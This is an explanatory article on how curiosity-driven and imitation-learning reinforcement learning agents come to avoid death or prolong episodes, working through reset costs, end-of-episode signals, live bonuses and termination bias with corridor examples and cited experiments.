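# Death avoidance and survival behavior in curiosity-driven agents

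## Curiosity rewards, episodes and resets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number the agent receives after each action. A designer usually decides what earns it, such as scoring points in a video game. Since about 1990, researchers have also built agents that compute their own reward from how new or unpredictable their latest experience was. In 2017 and 2018, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the company OpenAI trained agents on this "curiosity" reward alone. Some of those agents learned to dodge enemies and make a game last longer, although nobody had rewarded them for staying alive.

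Death avoidance is learned behavior that makes death in the environment rarer or later. The term describes what an agent does, not its motive. Curiosity-driven agents learn this behavior mostly because of how they add up reward over time and what the training software does when a game ends.

### A five-square game

In a simple example, an agent starts on square 1 of a five-square corridor with a wall at each end. Square 3 is a pit, and square 5 holds a coin. At each step the agent can walk one square left or right, or jump two squares to the right. Landing in the pit kills it. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, and every other move gives 0.

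The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Here, the state is the square the agent stands on. "Walk right from 1, jump from 2, walk right from 4" is a policy that reaches the coin in three moves. In a real video game, the policy is a neural network that takes the screen image and outputs a probability for each button, and learning means adjusting the network's weights.

Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of rewards from a given step onward. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number below 1:

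G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the three-move route has a return of 0.9² = 0.81. An agent that steps back once from square 2 to square 1 before going on needs five moves and gets 0.9⁴, about 0.66. Practical systems use discount factors closer to 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

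Murphy also interprets the discount factor γ as assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction will end at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore looks ahead roughly 100 steps, and one with γ = 0.999 roughly 1,000. A reward 500 steps away keeps about 61 percent of its value with γ = 0.999 and less than 1 percent with γ = 0.99.

The value function gives the expected return from each state, assuming the agent goes on following its policy. Under the three-move policy with γ = 0.9, square 4 has a value of 1, square 2 a value of 0.9 and square 1 a value of 0.81. An untrained agent does not have these numbers and must estimate them. Most algorithms do so one move at a time, by pulling the estimate for the current state toward a target:

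target = r + γ × V(next state)

Here V is the agent's current estimate. Using an estimate in place of rewards that have not yet arrived is called bootstrapping. The algorithm then makes an action more likely if its result was higher than the estimate and less likely if it was lower. Suppose the agent jumps from square 1 and lands in the pit. The estimate was 0.81 and the result is 0, so the algorithm makes jumping from square 1 less likely. Death avoidance is easy to explain in this version of the game, because the only reward is on the far side of the pit.

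### Reward from the designer and reward from the agent

The coin is an extrinsic reward, one that the environment or its designer supplies. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own experience. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, requires that this computation use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, not hidden properties of the environment. The learning algorithm treats both kinds alike because it receives each as a number at every step.

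Researchers first wanted intrinsic reward to supplement the reward from the task. Many tasks have sparse rewards, meaning that almost every action gives a reward of zero, and an agent that never stumbles on the goal has nothing to learn from. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) added the two rewards together in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. One of their tests was a maze in the game Doom with a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 for everything else. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, a standard learning algorithm never learned to reach it, but the same algorithm with a curiosity reward added reached a perfect score.

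The next step was to remove extrinsic reward altogether. Pathak and colleagues did this in some of their experiments, including all of those on *Super Mario Bros.*, and Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) did it across 54 environments in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their main reason was that designing a dense, well-behaved reward function for every environment does not scale, whereas an agent that needs no reward function can train anywhere. They also pointed to developmental psychology, where researchers describe infants as exploring without a goal and picking up skills that prove useful later. No one had yet systematically studied what learning from intrinsic reward alone would produce.

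A purely curiosity-driven agent receives no extrinsic reward. Its designers may still record the game score, but only to evaluate its play afterwards. In an explanation for a general audience, OpenAI said that an environment normally returns an observation, a reward and an indicator that the episode has ended, but that in these experiments it returned only the observation. A rising score could still affect the agent's curiosity reward, but only if the score appeared on the screen and the change was hard to predict.

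### Three curiosity rewards

Curiosity rewards go back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described a controller that receives reward whenever its model of the world predicts wrongly. As the model improves, the reward shrinks, and the controller gets "bored" and moves on. The same paper replaced this reward with one for improvement in the model's predictions, because pure noise keeps producing errors and therefore reward (later writers call this the noisy-TV problem). Schmidhuber (2010) dates the error version to 1990 and the improvement version to 1991. The game-playing agents of 2017 and 2018 went back to rewarding error, largely because nobody had an efficient way to measure improvement at scale.

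The simplest curiosity reward needs no model, only a tally of visits:

r = 1/√N(s)

N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s. When the agent starts its hundredth game in the corridor, the reward for square 1 is 1/√100 = 0.1. If it then gets over the pit for only the fourth time, the reward is 0.5 for square 4 and 1 for a first visit to the coin square. Some researchers use 1/N instead, which falls faster and would reduce the reward for square 1 to 0.01. Counting works poorly in games that the agent sees as images, because almost every frame differs slightly from every earlier one and nearly all counts would stay at 1. Researchers can instead estimate how densely past experience covers the neighborhood of a frame, or drop counting and use prediction error.

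Prediction-error reward, in the form that Pathak and colleagues gave it, comes from two networks trained side by side, which they named the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. They began from the problem that predicting raw pixels is both hard and pointless. An agent looking at leaves in a breeze would never predict them correctly and would go on collecting reward for looking. So they trained one network, the inverse model, to guess which action the agent had taken from the frames before and after it. To make that guess the network must boil each frame down to a short list of numbers, its features φ, and since the leaves do not help with the guess, nothing pushes the features to record them. A second network, the forward model, then takes the present features and the chosen action and predicts the features of the next frame. The reward is the size of its mistake:

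r = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(next frame) − actual φ(next frame)‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists, and η is a scaling constant. Pathak and colleagues used 288 features per input, but this example uses two. Suppose the agent jumps the pit for the first time, and the model predicts features of (0.2, 1.0) but the actual features are (0.8, 0.2). The differences are 0.6 and 0.8, their squares add up to 1, and with η = 1 the reward is 0.5. After some practice the model predicts (0.7, 0.3). The squared differences now add up to 0.02, and the reward for the same jump is 0.01.

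Burda and colleagues simplified this in their large-scale study. They kept the forward model, written f, and used its plain squared error as the reward:

r = ‖f(frame, action) − φ(next frame)‖²

They then compared four choices of φ, including raw pixels and the inverse-model features. Of the choices that worked, a network with random weights that are never trained needed the least computation. Keeping the features fixed also makes the value function easier to learn. The reward already drifts as the forward model learns, and changing features would add a second source of drift.

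Random network distillation, or RND, goes a step further and leaves out the prediction of what happens next. Two members of the same team led this work later in 2018: Burda, Edwards and colleagues, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, set up a target network with fixed random weights and a predictor network that learns to copy the target's output on the frames the agent sees. The reward is the predictor's error on the current frame x:

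r = ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖²

The target gives each frame an arbitrary but fixed output, and the predictor has learned to match that output only for frames like those it has trained on. Suppose the target gives (2, −1) for square 4 and the untrained predictor gives (0, 0). The reward is 4 + 1 = 5. After a few visits, the predictor gives (1.5, −0.8) and the reward is 0.29. After more visits, it gives (1.9, −1.0) and the reward is 0.01.

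In principle, a perfect learner could copy the target everywhere, which would remove the reward for states it had never seen. The RND team tested whether a real network does this, using images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, which stood for familiar states, and mixed in varying numbers of one other digit. The error on new images of that other digit fell as its share of the training set grew, so the predictor had not simply learned to copy the target on all inputs. The test is small, but it measures the property that the reward depends on.

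Counts and RND score the agent's current state, while forward prediction scores the result of an action, so the agent can still earn a reward in a familiar room by doing something unfamiliar. All three rewards shrink with repetition, and none can fall below zero. In practice, researchers also divide the prediction-error rewards by a running measure of their spread, so the policy responds mainly to how states compare with one another and less to the absolute size of the reward. The reward can also run out. When Pathak and colleagues moved a trained Mario agent to the game's third level, it got stuck at a hard spot, received almost no reward from the stretch it already knew, and slowly got worse at playing.

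### Episodes, deaths and resets

An episode is one run of the environment, ending when the agent dies, completes the game or reaches a time limit. A reset then returns the environment to its starting state, and a new episode begins. In the corridor, the agent goes back to square 1.

A reset returns the agent to the start of the game but does not erase what it has learned. The policy network, the value estimates and the visit counts or predictor all carry over. Burda and colleagues typically ran 128 copies of a game in parallel to train a single policy, and a death in one copy did not interrupt the others. Dying still sets a curious agent back, because it has seen the opening areas most often and gets less curiosity reward there.

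Resets affect learning through the end-of-episode signal, or "done" flag, which makes the algorithm count no reward beyond that point. Formally, the flag marks the end as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where the reward is always zero. The learning target is then just the last reward r, without the term γ × V(next state).

That treatment suits a pit or a coin but not a time limit, which designers often add only to keep training varied. Suppose the clock runs out as the agent walks from square 1 to square 2. If the algorithm handles this as a death, the target for square 1 is 0, as though square 2 were fatal. If it handles it as an interruption, the target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is correct. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) called the first treatment a common mistake in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. They tested both kinds of time limit on a simulated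 one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. When they built the limit into the task and let the robot see the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment and fall, since falling then did not reduce its reward. When they trained it on episodes of only 200 steps but carried the value estimate past the cut-off, it learned to hop for at least a million steps. Separating the two kinds of ending is now standard, and the experiments in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) do so by switching off bootstrapping at true terminal states but not at time limits.

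Designers can also withhold the flag for deaths. The algorithm then uses a non-episodic return, which keeps adding up future rewards after death and reset, so the target for falling into the pit becomes r + γ × V(square 1). Burda and colleagues write that "death is just another transition to the agent." They trained their purely curiosity-driven agents this way because the flag itself can reveal information about the task.

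"Survival" in these experiments therefore means longer episodes or fewer deaths, and a game agent that dies starts again. Longer episodes don't always mean fewer deaths. An agent that moves back and forth between squares 1 and 2 until the time limit never dies and has the longest possible episodes, yet it has learned nothing about pits. An agent that heads straight for the coin never dies either, but its episodes last three moves.

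## Why a reset makes dying costly to a curious agent

When designers withhold the end-of-episode signal, training does not penalize death directly. Burda and colleagues still saw agents avoid dying in their large-scale study. They explained that death returns the agent to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well, so it earns little curiosity reward there.

### From the pit back to square 1

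Suppose an agent is learning this in a longer corridor, which has hundreds of squares with pits along the way, and it moves one square per step. It can already get through the first 100 squares, where its predictions are good and the curiosity reward has dropped to 0.1 per step. The frontier is the area beyond them that it has barely seen, where the reward is 1 per step. The agent then falls into a pit at the frontier.

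1. The game resets and puts the agent on square 1. Without a flag, the learning algorithm treats the fall as an ordinary move from the frontier to square 1.
2. The agent walks back. For 100 steps it earns 0.1 per step, where it had been earning 1.
3. The algorithm adds up the rewards that followed the fall. Burda and colleagues collected experience in stretches of 128 steps, so if the agent dies early in a stretch, the same stretch contains the whole walk back. For later rewards the algorithm relies on its value estimate.
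4. The total is lower than the estimate for the frontier, so the algorithm makes the fatal move less likely.

The agent gets plenty of practice estimating the value of square 1, because it restarts there after every death in each of the 128 copies of the game.

Burda and colleagues proposed this explanation for what they saw, but did not test it by changing where the agent went after a death. The only support for it is therefore the arithmetic of the return and how well it fits the agents' behavior.

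### Alice's game over

In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues made the argument with a human player, Alice, who wants to try a tricky maneuver in a video game that might get her into a secret room. She will quite likely get a game over, but the room would be very interesting. If a game over reduced all her future reward to zero, she might be far too cautious to try. They argued that the real cost to her is the opportunity cost of having to play through the game from the beginning, which is presumably less interesting now that she has played it for some time.

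They concluded that an agent's intrinsic return should cover all the new states it could find in the future, whether in one episode or several. They tested this on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps, using agents that received no reward for the score. Agents with a non-episodic return found more rooms than those whose return stopped at game over. This supports the argument about exploration, but the number of rooms found does not measure how often the agents died or how careful they were.

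### The size of the reset cost

The reset cost is the intrinsic reward an agent loses by going back to familiar states. Let F be the reward per step at the frontier, S the reward per step in the familiar stretch, k the number of steps the way back takes, and γ the discount factor. An agent that stays at the frontier for good has a return of

F + γF + γ²F + … = F / (1 − γ)

An agent that dies earns S for k steps and F from then on:

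S(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ) + γᵏF / (1 − γ)

From step k onward the two agents earn the same, so the difference comes only from the walk back:

reset cost = (F − S)(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

The formula leaves out any reward for the death itself, which can be large if the agent has rarely seen that kind of death. With the corridor's numbers, F = 1, S = 0.1 and k = 100, it gives these results:

| Discount factor γ | Value of staying | Value after dying | Reset cost | Share of value lost |
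|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 43 | 57 | 57% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 914 | 86 | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 9,910 | 90 | 1% |

The value an agent loses to a reset rises with the discount factor γ but never exceeds 90, because the agent loses 0.9 on each of 100 steps and discounting can only reduce that total. The value of staying has no such limit, so more patient agents (those with γ closer to 1) lose a smaller share of their value by dying.

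The agent also loses more by dying the further it has come. With γ = 0.99, it loses about 9 if it dies 10 steps from the start, 57 at 100 steps and 86 at 300 steps. By this formula, it has little reason to be careful near the start and more reason as it gets further.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and Alice's maneuver works half the time. It is worth trying if the secret room adds more than 57 to the reward she would earn anyway. If she could earn nothing after a game over, the room would have to add more than 100.

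Whether a more patient agent should take more risks depends on the reward for success. For a one-time reward of 50, an agent with γ = 0.99 should take the risk if its chance of success is above 53 percent. An agent with γ = 0.999 needs a chance above 63 percent, because it loses more from a reset. But if success permanently raises the frontier reward from 1 to 1.2, the gain is worth 20 to the first agent and 200 to the second, so the first needs a 74 percent chance and the second only 30 percent. Discovering a large new area is more like the permanent gain, as long as the area stays interesting.

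The RND experiments give only weak evidence on this point. Without the game score as a reward, non-episodic agents with a discount factor of 0.999 found more rooms than those with 0.99, and one run reached 21 rooms. With the score added, raising the intrinsic discount factor to 0.999 made performance worse.

The effect of a loss on the policy also depends on the training method. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent estimated. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues rescaled the advantages in each batch of experience to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A loss of 86 therefore affects the policy much more when the other gains and losses in the batch are small than when they are in the hundreds.

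Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), argues that Atari games give an agent no strong incentive to be careful. An agent that loses gets to play the same game again, so from its own perspective it has only moved back to the starting state, and it can recover from any mistake. The formula supports this view for very patient agents, which lose about 1 percent of their value when γ = 0.9999. It does not support it for a curious agent with γ = 0.99, the setting that the RND team used for curiosity rewards in most of its experiments. Such an agent can recover from any death, but it loses more than half of what it stood to earn.

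### Resets as a price in robot experiments

Evidence that agents weigh resets against reward comes from experiments in which designers set the rewards. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained simulated robots to move forward as fast as possible. When a robot was about to fall, the software reset it and gave it a penalty of 10. Some agents learned from a return that included rewards after the reset, and others from one that excluded them.

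The agents with a continuing return mostly earned more reward per step but also reset more often. The gap in resets was largest for a humanoid robot. With the soft actor-critic algorithm, it reset about 164 times in 10,000 steps when the return continued and about once when it stopped. Its reward per step was 8.0 when the return continued and 6.2 when it stopped. Wan and colleagues suggest that the robot reset so often probably because the penalty was small compared with what it gained by moving aggressively.

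Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut the humanoid's resets from about 215 to about 2, while its reward per step, excluding the penalty, stayed at 7.6. Resets also fell for most other combinations of robot and algorithm. With soft actor-critic, however, a two-legged walking robot averaged 76 resets under the low penalty and 198 under the high one, with large differences between runs.

The researchers chose the size of the penalty in these experiments, whereas a curious agent's loss from a reset comes from the difference between two levels of curiosity reward. The experiments are still relevant to this mechanism because the learning problem is the same. In both cases the reset is an ordinary transition, and the agent avoids it only as much as the penalty or lost reward justifies.

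### When dying pays more than staying

If F is smaller than S, the reset cost is negative and the agent gains by dying. Suppose the agent has reached a dead end with nothing left to discover, where F = 0.05, while S = 0.1, k = 100 and γ = 0.99 as before. Staying is worth 0.05/0.01 = 5. Dying is worth 6.3 for the walk back plus 1.8 for staying at the dead end afterwards, about 8.2 in total. Dying every time it got back to the dead end would be better still, because the agent would receive 0.1 per step indefinitely, which is worth 10.

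"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" describes the same danger with designer-supplied rewards. If the return from the game score were non-episodic, meaning it kept counting rewards after a game over, an agent could collect a reward near the start, deliberately end the game and repeat this endlessly. The method therefore uses an episodic return for the score and a non-episodic one for curiosity, with a separate value estimate for each, and adds the two estimates.

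OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes a bug that briefly undid this arrangement by setting an array to zero, which made the score's return non-episodic. The researchers found the bug while investigating why the value estimate for the score rose and fell in a suspiciously regular cycle. They mention it among the bugs whose repair noticeably improved the agent, but do not report whether the agent had begun to restart on purpose.

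### What the mechanism needs

A reset discourages dying only if the agent returns to a familiar place and still has its record of that place. The RND experiments met the first condition by switching off random starts. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (Parisi, Dean and colleagues, 2021) shows why the second matters. Some methods reset their visit counts to zero at the start of each episode, which stops an agent from going back and forth between the same few states. But if curiosity is the only reward, the opening states then look new in every episode and give higher rewards. In the formula, S rises back to its original level with each death, so an agent that has used up the novelty around it can renew its rewards by dying. Parisi and colleagues instead reset the counts at random, with a probability of at most 1 − γ per step, so a new episode usually begins with the old counts.

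The frontier must also still offer reward for a reset to be costly. The Mario agent that got stuck on the game's third level had almost no reward left to earn. With F and S both near zero, the reset cost is also near zero, and the agent has little reason to avoid death or seek it. Parisi and colleagues point out that any policy is optimal once all rewards are zero.

An agent cannot explore onward from a promising place if it cannot get back there. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways an agent can fail to return. In detachment, the algorithm forgets how to reach the place. In derailment, the random actions the agent takes in order to explore knock it off course on the way. The paper reports a likely case of derailment in a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf. An agent with a count-based curiosity reward never learned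 to grasp the object reliably, even though it received reward for touching it.

The formula assumes that the agent always gets back in k steps. Suppose instead that half of its attempts end in another death just short of the frontier. With the corridor's numbers and γ = 0.99, the loss from a reset rises from 57 to about 70. The agent therefore loses more by dying when the way back is difficult but possible. If it can never get back, it has nothing further to lose by dying again.

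Finally, the agent must die often enough to learn what causes death and what follows. Its algorithm makes a fatal move less likely only after the agent has tried that move, or one its network treats as similar. Agents died often in these games, partly because of how the researchers set up the experiments. In the RND experiments, the software repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose a quarter of the time, a common precaution against memorized button sequences, so even a well-trained agent would sometimes have stumbled into hazards.

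### Random starts, checkpoints and extra lives

Random starts reduce the loss from a reset because the agent no longer returns to the same well-known stretch. If every death led to a partly new map with S = 0.9, the loss at γ = 0.99 would drop from 57 to about 6. If the new map were more interesting than the old frontier, the agent would gain by dying. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, describes exploration methods that draw each starting state from a chosen distribution so that the agent has to learn from places it has seldom visited.

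Whether a new map counts as new depends on how the agent measures novelty. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, trained agents to cross a series of rooms with lava walls, where touching a wall ended the episode. The agents received a reward for reaching the goal and a curiosity reward of 1/√N for each location, where N is the number of visits over the whole of training. Their average score was 0.99 with a single map, 0.59 with three maps chosen at random, 0.02 with ten, and 0 with a new map every episode. Locations on a new map counted as familiar if the agent had visited the same coordinates on other maps.

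When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages instead of locations, the same lifetime reward scored 0.99 even with endless new maps. Messages such as "It's a wall" mean the same thing on every map, so an agent's experience with them carries over. These scores measure task performance, not deaths, but they suggest that random starts weaken the reset mechanism in two ways. A novelty measure that distinguishes new maps from old ones raises S toward F, while one that doesn't makes both unreliable.

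Checkpoints shorten the way back. If a death returns the agent to a point 10 steps from the frontier, the loss falls from 57 to about 9. Go-Explore, introduced by Ecoffet and colleagues, takes this to its limit. It keeps an archive of the states it has found and can return the agent to any of them by restoring the game's saved memory, so k is zero and the agent loses nothing by dying. The method exceeded average human scores in eleven Atari games that had been difficult for earlier agents, and its search did not need a policy that avoided death. The researchers then used the best routes from the search to train a policy that could play under unpredictable conditions.

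Extra lives delay the reset. In the RND experiments, an episode continued after the agent lost a life, so only the last death sent it back to the start. Losing an earlier life brings the reset closer. Suppose it cuts the time to the reset from 400 steps to 200. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 57 at the reset is discounted to about 1 at 400 steps and about 7.6 at 200, so losing the life amounts to a loss of about 6.6, roughly a ninth of a full reset. The agent can learn this difference only if its observations show how many lives remain.

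### Rewards that shrink during training

The derivation treats F and S as constants, but real curiosity rewards shrink as the agent learns. If the frontier reward falls by 1 percent with each step the agent spends there, while everything else stays as before and γ = 0.99, staying is worth about 50 instead of 100, and the reset cost falls from 57 to about 26. After about 160 steps, the frontier reward is down to 0.2. That is still twice the reward at the starting position, but staying at the frontier for good is already worth less than dying. An agent reaches this point if it cannot get any further, but not if it keeps finding new areas, because its frontier then moves with it.

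Researchers partly control how fast the curiosity reward fades. The RND team noted that its policy had to find and exploit these rewards before they disappeared. Running more copies of the game in parallel would have made the predictor learn faster, so the team trained it on only part of the data, a quarter with 128 copies and about 3 percent with 1,024. The curiosity reward then faded at roughly the same rate.

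The formula also assumes that an agent that survives now will survive from then on. If it faces a 1 percent chance of death at every step at the frontier, the loss from a reset at γ = 0.99 drops from 57 to about 35, because avoiding one death only postpones the next. The loss is therefore largest for agents that already play well, while an agent that dies every few steps gains little by avoiding any one death.

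## How an end-of-episode signal rewards staying alive

Without an end-of-episode signal, what an agent loses by dying depends on how much less interesting the start of the game is than the frontier. If the training software sends the signal at death, the algorithm counts no reward after that point, so the agent loses all the future reward it expected, however interesting the start is. Even a dull place is then worth more than the end of the game. This produces survival bias, a pull toward long episodes that arises when per-step rewards are positive and ending counts as zero.

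### Why every extra step pays

Curiosity rewards never fall below zero. For the agent at the frontier of the long corridor, staying is again worth 100 with γ = 0.99. If the signal cuts off the return at death, everything after the fall is worth 0, so dying reduces the return by the full 100. Without the signal, dying reduced it by 57.

| Discount factor γ | Cost of death, signal withheld | Cost of death, signal sent |
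|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 57 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 86 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 90 | 10,000 |

The middle column shows the value lost in a reset, which never exceeds 90. The right-hand column shows F/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. With the signal, an agent always loses all of its value by dying, so a more patient agent loses more.

The signal also makes the agent careful where it has nothing to discover. In the familiar part of the corridor, each step earns 0.1. If the return continues after a fall into a pit, an agent that stays there loses nothing, because it restarts and keeps earning 0.1 per step. If the signal cuts off the return, the agent loses 0.1/0.01 = 10 from the same fall.

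Adding a constant c to every reward shows how the two cases differ. Without the signal, the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so it changes no decision. With the signal, it adds

c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

where T is the number of steps left in the episode. For c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that comes to 6.3 if the agent lives another 100 steps and 9.8 if it lives another 400. A curiosity reward that averages 0.1 is equivalent to a flat payment of 0.1 for being alive plus some variation around it. Dividing the rewards by their spread, as researchers usually do, does not remove this payment, because a positive number divided by a positive number stays positive.

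### Agents paid only for being alive

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues point out that an agent can get a high score in some Atari games from a reward of 1 for every step it is alive and 0 on death. Their example is *Breakout*, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play while the ball knocks out bricks. Keeping the ball in play for a long time also breaks many bricks, so an agent that only prolongs the game scores well.

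This is what they meant by saying the signal can reveal information about the task. They write that with the signal, many Atari games "become too simple," so playing them well would be weak evidence about curiosity. They add that earlier experiments without extrinsic reward had neglected this point. The 2017 experiments in which a curious agent played *Super Mario Bros.* are an example.

If the rewards are negative, the agent tries to end the episode as quickly as possible. Suppose every move in the five-square corridor gives a reward of −1 and reaching the coin on square 5 adds 1. With γ = 0.99, the three-move route to the coin has a return of about −1.99. Jumping into the pit immediately has a return of −1, so the agent does that. It would prefer to fetch the coin only if the coin's reward were more than about 2.

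Negative rewards do not shorten episodes if the agent can find a place where it receives none. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to find an invisible path across a grid. An agent that fell off the path returned to the start, and the episode continued until it reached the goal or 128 steps had passed. When each fall also carried a penalty of 1/128, agents with every type of network tested stopped exploring. They never fell or reached the goal, and their episodes lasted the full 128 steps. When the researchers added a novelty bonus, the agents began to reach the goal again, but they also fell again, between 6 and 14 times per episode in the two network types for which the paper lists falls. Judged only by falls and episode length, the agents that had stopped exploring would seem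 better at surviving.

### The live bonus as a baseline

Researchers have used a constant reward on purpose, as a simple aid to learning. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), Zheng, Oh and Singh compared their method of learning an intrinsic reward function with a "live bonus" added to the game score at every step. The idea is that an agent that lives longer has more chances to score. They tried four bonus sizes on two games and chose 0.01 per step. They then used that bonus on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps for each agent.

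The learned reward beat the live bonus on 13 of the 15 games. It lost on *Space Invaders*, by 11 percent on a scale normalized by human scores, and on *Asterix*, by 7 percent. Zheng and colleagues also compared the learned reward with an agent that received only the game score, and the two comparisons together show roughly what the constant did:

- On *Asterix*, the learned reward was 44 percent ahead of the score-only agent but behind the live bonus, so the constant helped a great deal.
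- On *Breakout*, it was 14 percent ahead of the score-only agent and only 3 percent ahead of the live bonus, so the constant accounted for most of the gain.
- On *Demon Attack*, it was 9 percent ahead of the score-only agent and 38 percent ahead of the live bonus, so the constant made the agent worse.

These agents also received the game score, so the experiment does not show how well they would have played with the live bonus alone. Zheng and colleagues expected a simulated robot trained only on the live bonus to fail completely, because nothing would encourage it to move forward. Adding the live bonus to the designer's reward helped two of their five robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker.

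The size of the constant matters too. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged walker with a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step, with ten runs for each, and then tested it without counting the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked best by a wide margin. Without a bonus, the walker rarely discovered how to walk and tended to fall forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced and never took a step. A similar problem occurred when the policy set target angles for the joints instead of forces. A single fixed set of angles keeps the robot standing and earning the bonus, so learning tended to get stuck there.

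An agent given a constant reward therefore learns to prolong the episode in whatever way the environment allows. In *Breakout*, it can only do this by continuing to hit the ball, which looks like skill, but a robot can do it by standing still.

### The same bias in imitation learning

Survival bias does not depend on curiosity. Some of the clearest evidence comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from a reward function. In one common method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert. The agent earns more reward the more its steps resemble the expert's. Two formulas for this reward are in common use:

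r = −log(1 − D), which is never negative

r = log D, which is never positive

Both formulas rise with D, so they rank steps in the same order by how much they look like the expert's. When the discriminator cannot tell the two apart (D = 0.5), the first gives a reward of 0.69 per step and the second gives −0.69. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) pointed out that GAIL and several methods built on it implicitly give absorbing states a reward of zero. The sign of the formula then determines whether the agent gains by continuing the episode or by ending it. The positive formula had worked well in environments that need a survival bonus, which the negative formula cannot provide.

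Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, worked out when an agent with positive rewards should avoid finishing its task. Suppose a perfect discriminator pays R for each step the expert would take and 0 for any other. The agent has followed the expert up to the last step. If it takes that step, it earns R and the episode ends. If it instead alternates between a wrong step and a right one forever, it earns nothing now, R at the next step, nothing after that, and so on:

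γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR / (1 − γ²)

This is at least as large as R when γ ≥ 1 − γ², or when γ is above about 0.618. Practical discount factors are all far above this threshold, so the agent prefers looping to finishing. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth about 50 times as much.

They then tested five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent only had to reach a goal, and in DoorKey it first had to fetch a key and open a door. The other three could also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red one counted as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one, and opening the blue one ended the episode. In DistShift, it had to cross a room without touching lava. Some agents received a constant reward, which is what the formulas give if the discriminator learns nothing. The table shows the share of test episodes in which the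 agent completed the task.

| Reward per step | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant, +0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant, −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

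With positive rewards, the agents almost never finished the task, and their episodes ran to the time limit in all five worlds. They had learned only to survive, even though they had 1,000 recordings of an expert finishing the task. The agent with a constant negative reward solved Empty every time without learning anything from the expert, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop losing reward. It never succeeded in RedBlueDoors, because going straight to the blue door ends the episode sooner. Jena and colleagues call this termination bias.

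The last row uses the "neutral" reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when a step looks like the expert's and negative when it does not. Looping no longer increases the total reward, because each wrong step subtracts as much as a right step adds. This reward did at least as well as the others in every world. Each method had only three training runs with 20 test episodes each, but the gap between the positive rewards and the rest is too large for that to matter.

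*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to three states. The agent can move back and forth between the first two for up to ten steps, or go from the second to the third, which ends the episode. The best policy is to keep going in the version where every step gives a reward of 1, and to end the episode as soon as possible in the version where every step gives −1. The learning algorithms saw an expert's behavior but not these rewards.

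Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL, with 15 training runs for each. Two matched the expert when the task rewarded long episodes but did worse than random play when it rewarded short ones. The third did the reverse. Whether the agent survived therefore depended on which implementation of the same algorithm the researchers used. Testing only the task that rewarded long episodes would have made two of the three look like excellent imitators.

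They also tested an algorithm that learns a reward function from comparisons between pairs of short clips. Its implementation used clips of equal length, which all have the same total reward in this task. The comparisons therefore gave no information, and the agent kept using its random initial reward function. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance, but any long episodes in these runs were due only to the random initial weights.

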